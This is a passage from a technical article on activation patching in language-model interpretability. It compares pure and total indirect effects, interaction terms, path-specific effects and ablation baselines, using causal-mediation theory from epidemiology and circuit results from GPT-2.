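Both m and b are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. An experimenter who can overwrite m has four possible runs:

| | Rest of the network on the corrupted prompt (b = 0) | Rest of the network on the clean prompt (b = 1) |
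|---|---|---|
| m = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| m = 1 | 1 | 4 |

The total effect of going from the corrupted prompt to the clean one is 4 − 0 = 4. Restoring m in the corrupted run, by setting it to 1, raises the output from 0 to 1, a gain of 1. Corrupting m in the clean run, by setting it to 0, lowers the output from 4 to 1, a loss of 3. An experimenter who ran only the first test might report that m accounts for a quarter of the behaviour, while one who ran only the second might report three quarters.

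Neither has made a mistake. With x for the clean prompt, x* for the corrupted one and M for the component, restoring measures the pure indirect effect,

PIE = Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*) = 1 − 0 = 1,

and corrupting measures the total indirect effect,

TIE = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x*)) = 4 − 1 = 3.

"Total" here means that the quantity includes the part of m's contribution that appears only when b is also active. It doesn't mean the total effect of the prompt, which is 4. The two indirect effects differ by the interaction, which is 2, the coefficient of mb.

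Direct effects come in the same two versions. Changing b from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the output if m stays at 0 (the pure direct effect) and 3 if m stays at 1 (the total direct effect). In *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014) work through the possible sums of a direct and an indirect effect. The sum always equals the total effect of the input when one of the two is pure and the other is total. Here 1 + 3 and 3 + 1 both give the correct 4, while two pure effects give 2 and two total effects give 6. They write that the choice between the two valid sums is somewhat arbitrary in many contexts, since it amounts to counting the interaction as part of either the direct or the indirect effect.

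Ban and colleagues pair the total indirect effect with the pure direct effect, which always sum to the total effect. They present this as an advantage over Vig and colleagues, who paired two pure effects. The advantage comes from the pairing and does not require a logarithmic scale, because the two effects also sum to the total effect when measured as plain differences.

### Rival names for the same two numbers

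Pearl's natural indirect effect starts from the reference condition and changes only the mediator. It is therefore the pure indirect effect, which is 1 in the toy network. Vig and colleagues use the name in the same way. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, instead define the natural indirect effect with the treatment held at its new value, which gives 3 in the toy network. Ban and colleagues also use this second definition, and they point out that what Vig and colleagues computed as the natural indirect effect is the pure indirect effect.

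Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) give the most explicit treatment for language models in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They prove that restoring a component computes the pure indirect effect, while corrupting it computes what they call the natural indirect effect. They cite Pearl for their definition but explain in a footnote that he held the treatment at the other value. They chose the newer usage because corrupting is now the more common experiment. Other papers drop the adjective. For example, *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) restores components in a corrupted run and calls the gain the "Indirect Effect".

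| Experiment | Result in the toy network | Names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Restore M in the corrupted run | 1 | Pure indirect effect (Vaidyanathan and colleagues); natural indirect effect (Pearl, Vig and colleagues); indirect effect (*Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*) |
| Corrupt M in the clean run | 3 | Total indirect effect (Robins and Greenland); natural indirect effect (Andrews and Didelez, Ban and colleagues, Vaidyanathan and colleagues) |

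Even "pure" and "total" depend on which prompt counts as the reference. Suppose a second researcher studies the same toy network but calls the first prompt corrupted and the second one clean. The total effect is now 0 − 4 = −4. When this researcher restores m, the run starts from y = 4, m changes to 0, and y falls to 1, so the pure indirect effect is −3. It is the same run that gave the first researcher a total indirect effect of 3. In the same way, the run that gave a pure indirect effect of 1 now gives a total indirect effect of −1. In general,

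PIE(x*, x) = −TIE(x, x*).

This can easily happen with language models. "John gave a drink to" and "Mary gave a drink to" are both ordinary prompts, and either could be the clean one. (Here the minus sign disappears if the researcher also swaps the right and wrong answers in the logit difference.) In Vig and colleagues' experiment, "The nurse said that" is the unedited text, so some readers might call it the clean prompt and say that the patch from "man" corrupts it. Others would treat "man" as the source of clean activations and say that the patch restores a neuron. Whatever name a paper uses, it can make clear what it measured by stating which prompt the run started from and which prompt the patched activation came from.

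### Why medicine needs an assumption that no trial can check

Computing Pearl's indirect effect for a patient requires Y(x*, Z(x)), the outcome without the drug but with the amount of aspirin the patient would take on it. Researchers have to give the patient the drug to learn that amount, and then they can no longer observe what the same aspirin would have done without the drug. Andrews and Didelez explain that Robins and Greenland saw a direct solution, a crossover trial without carryover effects. Researchers would observe each patient on the drug, return everything to its earlier state, and then observe the same patient without the drug, but this is rarely possible.

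Researchers therefore combine information from two groups. The treated patients show how common each aspirin dose is on the drug, and the untreated patients show the average outcome at each dose. In the simplest case, with no confounding to adjust for, the estimate is

E[Y(x*, Z(x))] = Σ_z E[Y | x*, z] · P(Z = z | x).

This formula assumes that people who would take a certain dose when on the drug would respond to that dose, when off the drug, as everyone else would. More exactly, Y(x*, z) must be independent of Z(x) for every dose z. Statisticians call this cross-world independence, because Y(x*, z) describes a world where the patient doesn't take the drug and Z(x) describes one where the same patient does.

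The formula can be far from the true indirect effect when the assumption fails. Suppose half of all patients would take aspirin if they were on the drug, and none would take it otherwise. Aspirin without the drug cures half of all patients, and nobody recovers with neither. The formula gives an indirect effect of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is correct if the assumption holds. But the true indirect effect is 0.5 if the patients who would take aspirin are exactly the ones it cures, and 0 if they are exactly the ones it doesn't cure. A trial that randomised both the drug and the aspirin could give the same results in all three cases.

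Richardson and Rotnitzky note that no randomised experiment could observe both quantities that the assumption relates, even in principle. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) separates this assumption from the usual ones about confounding because no physical experiment can ensure it. Pearl's causal models imply the assumption once the graph contains all the common causes, since they treat the unexplained influences on each variable as independent of one another. Robins's models do not assume this independence across worlds, so they do not give a single estimate of the indirect effect.

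The assumption can fail even when the usual checks for confounding pass. Andrews and Didelez imagine a study of whether knee replacement improves older people's quality of life by letting them walk faster. A gene damages natural knees and so slows people who have not had surgery. It cannot affect an artificial knee, but makes surgical scars heal badly, which lowers quality of life after the operation. The gene does not confound walking speed and quality of life in either world, because without surgery it affects quality of life only through walking speed, and with surgery it does not affect walking speed. But it links walking speed without surgery to quality of life with surgery, which cross-world independence rules out. The gene is hypothetical, though each of its properties resembles something researchers have observed.

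Nabi and Benkeser describe the assumption as still controversial in 2026 and review three ways around it. Interventional effects are defined by giving each patient a random aspirin dose from the distribution of doses taken on the drug, instead of the dose that this patient would have taken. Separable effects are defined by imagining the drug divided into one ingredient that causes headaches and another that treats the disease, so that a trial could give either ingredient alone. The third way is to report bounds, which would be 0 and 0.5 in the aspirin example. The first two change the question, and the bounds may be too wide to be useful. Nabi and Benkeser themselves work out what extra information would remove the need for the assumption, such as a marker that shows in advance who would catch an infection if unvaccinated. They do not claim that such markers exist in most settings.

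### Why a network needs no such assumption

Robins and Greenland's crossover trial is easy to carry out on a neural network because one run doesn't affect the next. Patching the stored M(x) into a run on the other prompt therefore gives Y(x*, M(x)) directly. Since this doesn't combine one group's typical mediator with another group's typical response, no assumption that the two are independent is needed. The average over prompts is an average of known values, and the only statistical uncertainty is how well the chosen prompts represent others.

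This matters more for transformers than the medical examples suggest. Andrews and Didelez show that natural effects generally cannot be estimated from data when the treatment changes a variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome, even if researchers have measured that variable. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the transformer architecture guarantees such a variable for every component. The prompt changes the earlier layers, which feed both the component and the residual stream that passes around it. Researchers who only observed a transformer running would therefore need further assumptions to estimate most components' indirect effects, however many prompts they recorded. They can measure these effects directly by patching activations.

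### Effects along chosen paths

Patching a component lets everything downstream recompute, so its indirect effect combines all the routes from it to the output. A researcher may want to measure the effect along only one of them. In GPT-2 small, for example, an S-Inhibition Head might influence the answer by affecting the Name Movers, by changing an MLP layer, or by writing to the output directly.

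Pearl defined path-specific effects to measure how much changing X from x* to x affects the output through chosen paths. The researcher chooses a set of arrows in the causal graph, sets X to x, and recomputes each later variable in causal order. Inputs along the chosen arrows take their updated values, and inputs along all other arrows keep their values under x*. The path-specific effect is the difference between the resulting output and Y(x*).

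Consider a graph with X as the input, two components Z and W, and the output Y:

Z = X, W = Z + X, Y = W + Z.

Let x* = 0 and x = 1. The total effect is 3, because under x the values are Z = 1, W = 2 and Y = 3, while under x* everything is 0. To find the effect along X → Z → W → Y alone, a researcher computes:

1. Z = 1, because the arrow from X to Z is on the chosen path.
2. W = 1 + 0 = 1, with the new value of Z but the old value of X.
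3. Y = 1 + 0 = 1, with the new value of W but the old value of Z.

The path-specific effect is 1. In this calculation, Z sends 1 to W but 0 to Y. No single setting do(Z = z) can do that, because it sends the same value along every arrow out of Z. Patching Z as usual gives W = 1 and Y = 1 + 1 = 2, which combines the effect through W with the direct effect of Z on Y. Path patching performs calculations like the three-step one in real networks.

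Pearl describes these operations as switching inputs instead of fixing variables. He suggests they may be more fundamental to causation than interventions that set a variable's value. They are harder to study in medicine. The effect along X → Z → W → Y in his version of this graph cannot be estimated from data, even under the strong independence assumptions that suffice for ordinary natural effects.

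The three paths in the example contribute 1 each, and they add up to the total effect because the example is linear. Daniel and colleagues studied the general case with two mediators, using the example of heavy drinking affecting blood pressure through body mass and through a liver enzyme. If the first mediator can affect the second, there are four paths. Each path's effect has eight versions, which differ in whether the other paths are in their old or new state. There are 4,096 ways to pick one version for each path, and only 24 of them give effects that are guaranteed to add up to the total effect. Daniel and colleagues consider a full decomposition impractical even for three mediators.

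In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can go through one of 12 heads or around them all, and then through the MLP or around it, which makes 26 options. Even without counting token positions, that gives 26¹², or about 95 quadrillion, paths from input to output. Researchers can compute the effect along any of them, but they have to decide which few are worth measuring.

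## Interaction: how a component's effect depends on the rest of the network

The interaction is the difference between a component's total and pure indirect effects. It measures how much the component's effect changes when the rest of the network switches from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. In the toy network with a single multiplication, the pure effect was 1 and the total effect was 3, so the interaction was 2.

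### Four runs and a subtraction

Let x be the clean prompt, x* the corrupted one and M the component. The interaction is

INT = Y(x) − Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x*)) + Y(x*).

Its four terms are the outputs of the clean run, the corrupted run with M restored, the clean run with M corrupted, and the corrupted run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who write "NIE" for the total indirect effect, show how the terms cancel when one adds the pure indirect effect:

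PIE + INT = [Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*)] + [Y(x) − Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x*)) + Y(x*)] = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x*)) = TIE.

The total effect of the prompt then has three parts, TE = PIE + PDE + INT. PDE, the pure direct effect, is the effect of switching everything except M, Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*). In the toy network the sum is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.

Two cases illustrate the sign of the interaction. Suppose the output is 1 only when both M and the rest of the network are in their clean state, and 0 otherwise. Restoring M alone in the corrupted run then has no effect, corrupting M alone in the clean run lowers the output by 1, and the interaction is +1. If either one being clean is enough for an output of 1, restoring M raises the output by 1, corrupting it has no effect, and the interaction is −1.

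Swapping the "clean" and "corrupted" labels on the two prompts exchanges the pure and total effects and reverses their signs, but it doesn't change the interaction as long as the researcher scores the output the same way.

### Damage that heals and damage that lasts

The quantity comes from epidemiology. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes how Tyler VanderWeele divided a treatment's total effect into four parts. The first is the treatment's effect with the mediator fixed at a reference level, such as no aspirin. The second, the reference interaction, is how much that effect changes when the mediator moves to the level it would have without the treatment. The third, the mediated interaction, is the further change when the mediator moves to its level under the treatment, and its formula is the one above. The fourth is the pure indirect effect. The first two parts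 add up to the pure direct effect. The three-part sum for networks merges them, which suits networks because an activation has no obvious level that means "absent".

Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, illustrate the third part with simplified accounts of two diseases. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer, but only while the reflux continues, because the inflammation heals once the reflux stops. High doses of radiation damage the ovaries or testes, and this damage causes infertility even after the radiation has stopped.

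| | Reflux, inflammation, cancer | Radiation, damage, infertility |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure and damage | 1 | 1 |
| Damage without exposure | 0 | 1 |
| Exposure without damage | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Pure indirect effect | 0 | 1 |
| Total indirect effect | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | 1 | 0 |

In both cases, preventing the damage in an exposed patient prevents the disease, so the total indirect effect is the same. The cases differ only in a person who has the damage without the exposure. Similarly, a researcher who only corrupts components cannot tell whether a component produces the behaviour by itself or needs the rest of the network to be in its clean state.

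### The recanting witness

In a restoring experiment, the patched component has its clean value, while everything that bypasses it still comes from the corrupted prompt. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, studied when ordinary experiments can measure effects that require mixing values from two conditions in this way. Suppose we want the effect of X on Y along certain paths. A variable R, other than X, is a "recanting witness" if a chosen path runs from X through R to Y, but R also has a path to Y that is not chosen. R must then take the value it has when X = x along one path and the value it has when X = x* along the other. The term compares R to a witness who changes their story.

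One example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics, and patients take painkillers for the headaches. Researchers might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia is a recanting witness here because the question requires its value with AZT for its direct effect on survival, but its value without AZT for its effect on antibiotic use. The same question about painkillers has no recanting witness, because in this model headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

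Avin and colleagues proved that even a complete set of experiments cannot generally determine the effect when there is a recanting witness, because the calculation requires R's values under both x and x* for the same person. In their counterexample, R occurs in two thirds of untreated people and one third of treated people. The treatment might cause R in one third of people and prevent it in the rest, or it might prevent R in one third and make no difference to the others. Every possible experiment would give the same results in either case. Experiments are enough if there is no recanting witness and no hidden common causes link the variables.

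In a transformer, the residual stream that enters a layer is a recanting witness for every head in that layer, because it feeds each head and also continues past them. To measure the effect through one head alone, the stream must be clean where that head reads it and corrupted everywhere else, which patching can arrange. The bypass around a head consists of the stream and the other heads in its layer, while the bypass around an MLP layer is just the stream. In both cases, later layers respond nonlinearly to the sum of the component's output and the bypass, so the effect of one can depend on the other.

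Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the recanting witness as a reason to expect interaction in transformers, but each can occur without the other. The reflux example has an interaction but no recanting witness, because only the exposure feeds both paths. A purely linear transformer would have a recanting witness for every component but no interaction. Avin and colleagues note that in linear models, researchers can work out the effect despite a recanting witness. Interaction requires a bypass and nonlinear computation after it, and real transformers have both.

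### What limits the size of the interaction

Let z be the residual stream just after component M has written to it, and let Ψ(z) be the output, such as the logit difference, as a function of that stream. Write z′ for the stream in the corrupted run, δ_M for the change in M's output between the corrupted and clean prompts, and δ_B for the corresponding change in the bypass. The four runs then place the stream at

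z′, z′ + δ_M, z′ + δ_B and z′ + δ_M + δ_B,

which are the corners of a parallelogram. Now imagine making the two changes gradually, with

g(s, t) = Ψ(z′ + sδ_M + tδ_B),

where s and t each run from 0 to 1. The pure indirect effect is the change in g as s goes from 0 to 1 while t stays at 0. The total indirect effect is the same change while t stays at 1. Their difference therefore adds up how much the slope in s changes as t increases:

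INT = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ (∂²g/∂s∂t) ds dt = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B.

H̄ is the Hessian of Ψ, its matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the parallelogram. It describes how curved the function is. From this formula Vaidyanathan and colleagues obtain the bound

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖.

The interaction is at most the distance the component moves, times the distance its bypass moves, times the greatest curvature between the four runs. The toy network reaches this bound, since m and b both move by 1 and the curvature is 2. The interaction is zero if the component or the bypass does not change, or if their effects on the output add, as they do when Ψ is linear. The interaction can be small even when the bound is large, because Ψ may curve only in directions in which the component and its bypass do not move.

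Vaidyanathan and colleagues also moved the patched activations of six heads step by step from their clean to their corrupted values. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as expected if the curvature is about constant along the path.

### How much the two rankings disagree

Researchers often use patching to rank components, so it matters in practice whether the two effects give similar rankings. Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed both effects for every attention head, averaged each effect over many prompts, and compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

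| Task | Difference between clean and corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word switches between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect objects | The two names trade places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | One word changes | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Later year | The last two digits of a year become 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
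| Later year | As above | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |
| Indirect objects | Unrelated names, none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect objects | As above | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |

In the later-year task, the model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a two-digit number greater than 32.

According to the paper, the rankings agree when the two prompts are similar in meaning, because the component and its bypass then change only slightly. The number of changed words does not predict the correlation, though, since the later-year prompts differ in only two digits.

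Symmetry may explain part of the pattern. Suppose "John gave a drink to" and "Mary gave a drink to" swap roles as clean and corrupted prompt, and the right and wrong answers swap too. The restoring run for one order is then the corrupting run for the other, and it gives the same number. If a dataset uses both orders equally often, its average pure and total effects must be equal, however large the interactions are on single prompts. The same holds for subject-verb agreement if the clean word is singular as often as plural. Corrupted prompts that use unrelated names or the year 01 break this symmetry. Correlations on symmetric datasets could therefore be high because interactions cancel out in the average, even if they are not small.

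The low correlations can also exaggerate the disagreement, because most heads have little effect and tiny differences decide their order. With unrelated names in GPT-2 small, the heads ranked 32nd and 123rd by pure indirect effect have effects of 0.006 and −0.008, so about 90 ranks span just 0.014 in the logit difference. Whether the disagreement matters depends on the heads with large effects.

### A leading head that looks minor

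For the task with Mary and John, Vaidyanathan and colleagues report both effects for all 26 heads in the circuit proposed by Wang and colleagues. They averaged each effect over 1,000 pairs of prompts, using unrelated names in the corrupted prompt. The table shows nine of these heads and their ranks among all 144.

| Head | Group | Pure indirect effect | Interaction | Total indirect effect | Rank by pure effect | Rank by total effect |
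|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.0 | Name Mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
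| 4.11 | Previous Token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Head 9.9 (L9H9 in the paper) is a Name Mover, which copies the right name to the output. Restoring it in a run with unrelated names raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. But corrupting it in a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, so an experimenter who only corrupts heads would rank it twelfth. Restoring head 9.6 also raises the logit difference, but corrupting that head in a clean run raises it slightly too. One possible reason for these negative interactions is that other heads react when a Name Mover fails, which the section on backup components examines.

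Head 8.6 shows the opposite pattern. It normally steers the Name Movers' attention away from "John" and towards "Mary". Restoring only head 8.6 in the corrupted run hardly changes the logit difference, because the corrupted prompt contains neither name and the Name Movers have no "Mary" to copy. In a clean run, corrupting this head does more damage than corrupting any other. The effects of the Induction, Duplicate Token and Previous Token heads also depend on the rest of the circuit, because these heads supply the signal that the S-Inhibition heads use.

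The pure indirect effect varies a lot across prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, its standard deviation is larger than the absolute value of its average.

### Where interaction nearly disappears

Vig and colleagues found nearly additive effects for attention heads using sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with "was caring" and "was screaming" as the possible continuations. They changed "she" to "he" and patched each head's attention from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence. In GPT-2 small, they compared the pure and total indirect effects of single heads, sentence by sentence. The best-fitting line had a slope of 1.04 and passed through zero, so the total effect was on average about 4% larger than the pure one. The line explained 78% of the variation, so there could still be interactions on individual sentences.

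Their better-known result concerns additivity between heads. They summed the indirect effects of all the heads, patched one at a time, and compared the total with the effect of patching all the heads at once. Across versions of GPT-2, the two differed by 0.7% to 11.3%. A small difference means that the heads' separate effects nearly add up to their joint effect, but it doesn't show that each head has no interaction with its bypass.

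Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the near-additivity to the small size of the edit. Changing one pronoun moves the heads and the bypass only slightly, so the bound on the interaction is low. The total effects fit this explanation. In GPT-2 small, changing the pronoun raised the ratio between the two continuations by only 25% on average. Editing profession words multiplied the corresponding ratio by more than 100, and single neurons were far from additive under those edits. Almost any smooth function looks linear over a short enough distance, so near-additivity for a pronoun swap is weak evidence about larger changes to the prompt.

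Interaction is also rare in the artificial models that researchers use to test methods for finding circuits. The Tracr tool compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance. The compiled model keeps each variable of the program in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching a component then affects only the operations that use its output. An interaction can arise only if one of these operations also uses another variable that the corrupted prompt changes, for example by comparing two counts.

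Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 compiled programs and found interactions below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs in 99 of them. In the other 30, the interaction was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. When the interaction is zero, restoring a component and corrupting it give the same number, so most of these models can't be used to tell which measure works better. A method can score well on them without being tested on a component like head 9.9.

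### Removing the interaction or reporting it

A researcher who wants one number per component may prefer one that excludes the interaction. Several methods give such a number, but all have drawbacks.

The simplest method is to rank components by their pure indirect effect. A ranking by total indirect effect also counts the interaction. The table below shows how many of the circuit's 26 heads appear in the top 26 of each ranking.

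| Ranking | Circuit heads in the top 26 | Circuit heads left out |
|---|---|---|
| Pure indirect effect | 14 | S-Inhibition Head 8.6; all Duplicate Token and Previous Token Heads; three of the four Induction Heads; Backup Name Mover 11.2; both Negative Name Movers |
| Total indirect effect | 19 | Name Mover 9.6; Backup Name Movers 9.0, 10.2, 11.2 and 11.9; both Negative Name Movers |

Only three heads are missing from both lists, and all three have clearly negative effects on both measures, so ranking by absolute size would put them on both lists. The pure effect alone misses heads that need the rest of the circuit, and the total effect alone misses heads whose contribution shrinks when the rest of the circuit is active. The total effect's higher score, 19 against 14, does not show that it is the better measure, because Wang and colleagues found the circuit partly by disabling heads in otherwise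 clean runs, which favours heads that the total effect also detects.

Despite its name, the pure effect also depends on the rest of the network, because it is the effect a component has when everything else is in the corrupted state.

Another option is to choose prompts for which the average interaction is small, but this can hide the heads that a researcher is looking for. When the two names trade places, the pure and total rankings nearly agree, but all four Induction Heads fall outside the top 26 by total effect. With unrelated names, one of them ranks second in the whole network by the same measure.

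Changing the scale of the output can also remove some interactions. On the logarithmic scale that Ban and colleagues used, effects that combine by multiplying no longer interact. But the logit difference is already on a logarithmic scale, and the interactions in the table of heads are still large. On a single prompt, if an interaction makes restoring and corrupting effects point in opposite directions, no rescaling that preserves the order of outputs can remove it.

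Ikram and VanderWeele argue that mediated interaction can reflect a real process, such as damage that heals unless the exposure continues, and they object to treating it as a statistical nuisance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues agree in the case of neural networks and recommend reporting the interaction as a finding. Measuring it requires a second patched run for each component, so covering the heads of GPT-2 small on one pair of prompts takes 288 patched runs instead of 144. It also requires an actual corrupted prompt. Researchers who replace activations with an average over many prompts cannot compute the interaction, because no single input puts the rest of the network in the matching state.

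In GPT-2 small, the combination of pure effect and interaction broadly matches what the heads do:

- Name Movers and most Backup Name Movers have a positive pure effect and a negative interaction.
- Duplicate Token, Previous Token, Induction and S-Inhibition Heads have a small pure effect and a positive interaction.
- Negative Name Movers have a negative pure effect and a positive interaction.

The match is imperfect, because three of the eight Backup Name Movers lack the negative interaction typical of their group, and the sign alone does not separate the heads that feed the circuit from those that work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues had also already identified the groups by disabling sets of heads together. In a network that nobody has mapped this way, a negative interaction would show that a head contributes less when the rest of the network is in its clean state, but not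 which other components are responsible.

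## The baseline: what a component's effect is measured against

The effect of a component, such as an attention head, has no definite size without a baseline, the value that replaces the component's output. Researchers have used zeros, averages, activations from other prompts and random noise. A component can rank first with one baseline and have no effect with another.

### One component, three effects

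Suppose a component outputs 2 on the clean prompt, and the logit difference rises by 1 whenever that output rises by 1. The component's average output over a dataset is 1.5. On a corrupted prompt in which Mary and John trade roles, its output is −2.

| Replacement value | Effect | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 − 0 = 2 | How much does the component add to the logit difference on this prompt? |
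| Dataset mean, 1.5 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | How much more does it add on this prompt than on an average one? |
| Corrupted prompt, −2 | 2 − (−2) = 4 | How much would the logit difference fall if the component behaved as though the two people had traded roles? |

All three numbers are exact. Restoring and corrupting would give the same result here because there is no interaction. The numbers differ only because they are answers to different questions.

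The baseline can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second component outputs 3 on every prompt and has the same one-for-one influence on the score. Against zero its effect is 3, which puts it ahead of the first component. Against the mean or the corrupted prompt its effect is 0, because those values are also 3. Since it shifts the score by the same amount on every prompt, it belongs in an account of everything that raises the score on this prompt, but not in an account of how the model chooses between Mary and John.

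### What each replacement assumes

Zero ablation treats an output of zero as the absence of the component. This is true of the residual stream, since a component that outputs zero adds nothing to the sum. But the later layers were trained on sums that included the component's output. Li and Subramani (2026) point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model.

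Mean ablation keeps what a component's outputs have in common across a dataset and removes what varies, so what it removes depends on the dataset. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three different names, separately at each token position. Their averages kept the general form of the sentence but contained no information about a repeated name. An average over ordinary web text would have removed much of the sentence's form as well.

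Resampling replaces the component's activation with its activation on another prompt, drawn at random. The network does produce this value, but it carries information about that other prompt. The researcher can instead take the activation from a prompt chosen to match the clean prompt in all but one respect. This value is also a real activation, but the method assumes that such a prompt exists and that the one difference is what the researcher wants to study.

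With Gaussian noise, the experimenter corrupts the input instead of a component by adding random numbers to the token vectors of the key words. The noise typically has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors. The experimenter then restores components to their original values one at a time. This method needs no second prompt, but it assumes that the noise removes the information in the key words without doing other damage.

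A short calculation shows how far some of these can differ. Let m be a component's output, with mean μ and variance Var(m) across prompts. Let the network's output rise one for one with m, and measure the damage by the average squared change in the output. If m′ is the component's output on an independently drawn prompt, then

mean ablation: E[(m − μ)²] = Var(m)

zero ablation: E[m²] = Var(m) + μ²

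resampling: E[(m − m′)²] = 2 Var(m).

Zero ablation also counts the damage from removing any constant part of the output. Resampling does twice the damage of mean ablation because it inserts false information. If m is 1 for "Mary" and −1 for "John", mean ablation makes the network score the two names equally, while resampling makes it score the wrong name higher on half of the prompts.

The order can change in a nonlinear network. Suppose m is still 1 or −1, but the output is m². The output is then 1 on every prompt, and resampling m leaves it at 1. Mean ablation sets m to 0, a value that m never takes, and the output drops to 0. Mean ablation therefore measures an effect on every prompt, although the information in m made no difference to the output.

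### Deleting information without adding any

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a replacement can do harm. It can delete information that later layers need, or it can "spoof" them, by making the network treat the prompt as a different one or by giving it signals that contradict each other. They argue that only deletion should count towards a component's importance. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component with the constant that does the least harm:

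a* = argmin_a E[L(M_a(X), M(X))].

M(X) is the model's ordinary prediction on a prompt X, M_a(X) is its prediction with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two predictions are. a* is found by gradient descent, starting from the mean. In the linear example above, with squared error, a* is the mean. In the example with m², a* is 1 or −1, and the measured effect falls to zero.

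No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant. Any such replacement amounts to drawing a constant at random, so its expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants, each at least as high as the loss from the best one.

Li and Janson compared six replacements for the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. Their corrupted prompts used the same sentence with three unrelated names.

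| Replacement | Rank correlation with the corrupted-prompt effects | Loss from the optimal constant, as a share of the loss from this replacement (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resampled activation | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean over corrupted prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Corrupted prompt | 1 | 88.9% |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as the optimal constant. Resample ablation did a little under twice as much damage as mean ablation, roughly as the linear calculation predicts. Any damage beyond that done by the optimal constant must come from spoofing, because the optimal constant also carries no information about the prompt.

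The optimal constant may not be the right baseline for every purpose. It shows only how well the model could do without the component's information about the prompt, and Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing may remain with this baseline. A fitted constant can also supply information that all the prompts share, such as that the next word should be a name. When Li and Janson test a whole circuit, they fit a constant for each component with connections outside the circuit, so some of the circuit's good score may come from the fitting.

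The choice of replacement affects how good Wang and colleagues' circuit looks. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size has a loss only 29% lower than theirs. With the other replacements, an automated search finds circuits with fewer connections and a loss 84% to 85% lower. Li and Janson infer that the other replacements are misleading, because Wang and colleagues built their circuit from a detailed understanding of the model. The inference is reasonable, but it assumes that the circuit is nearly right, which such scores are partly meant to test.

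### Noise and replaced names

Zhang and Nanda compared Gaussian noise to replacing key words with similar ones, for example "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". They tested GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring several neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, in line with earlier work on where models store facts. With replacement, the peak hardly stood out. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, replacement gave sharper peaks than noise.

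They then tested GPT-2 small on the prompts about Mary and John. They either replaced the second "John" with "Mary" or added noise to it, then restored one head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. The table shows the results when they measured the probability of the correct name.

| Group | Detected with a replaced name | Detected with noise |
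|---|---|---|
| Name Movers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Duplicate Token Heads | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Induction Heads | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Negative Name Movers | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Neither method came close to finding the whole circuit. Noise also made head 0.10, a Duplicate Token Head that normally helps, look harmful.

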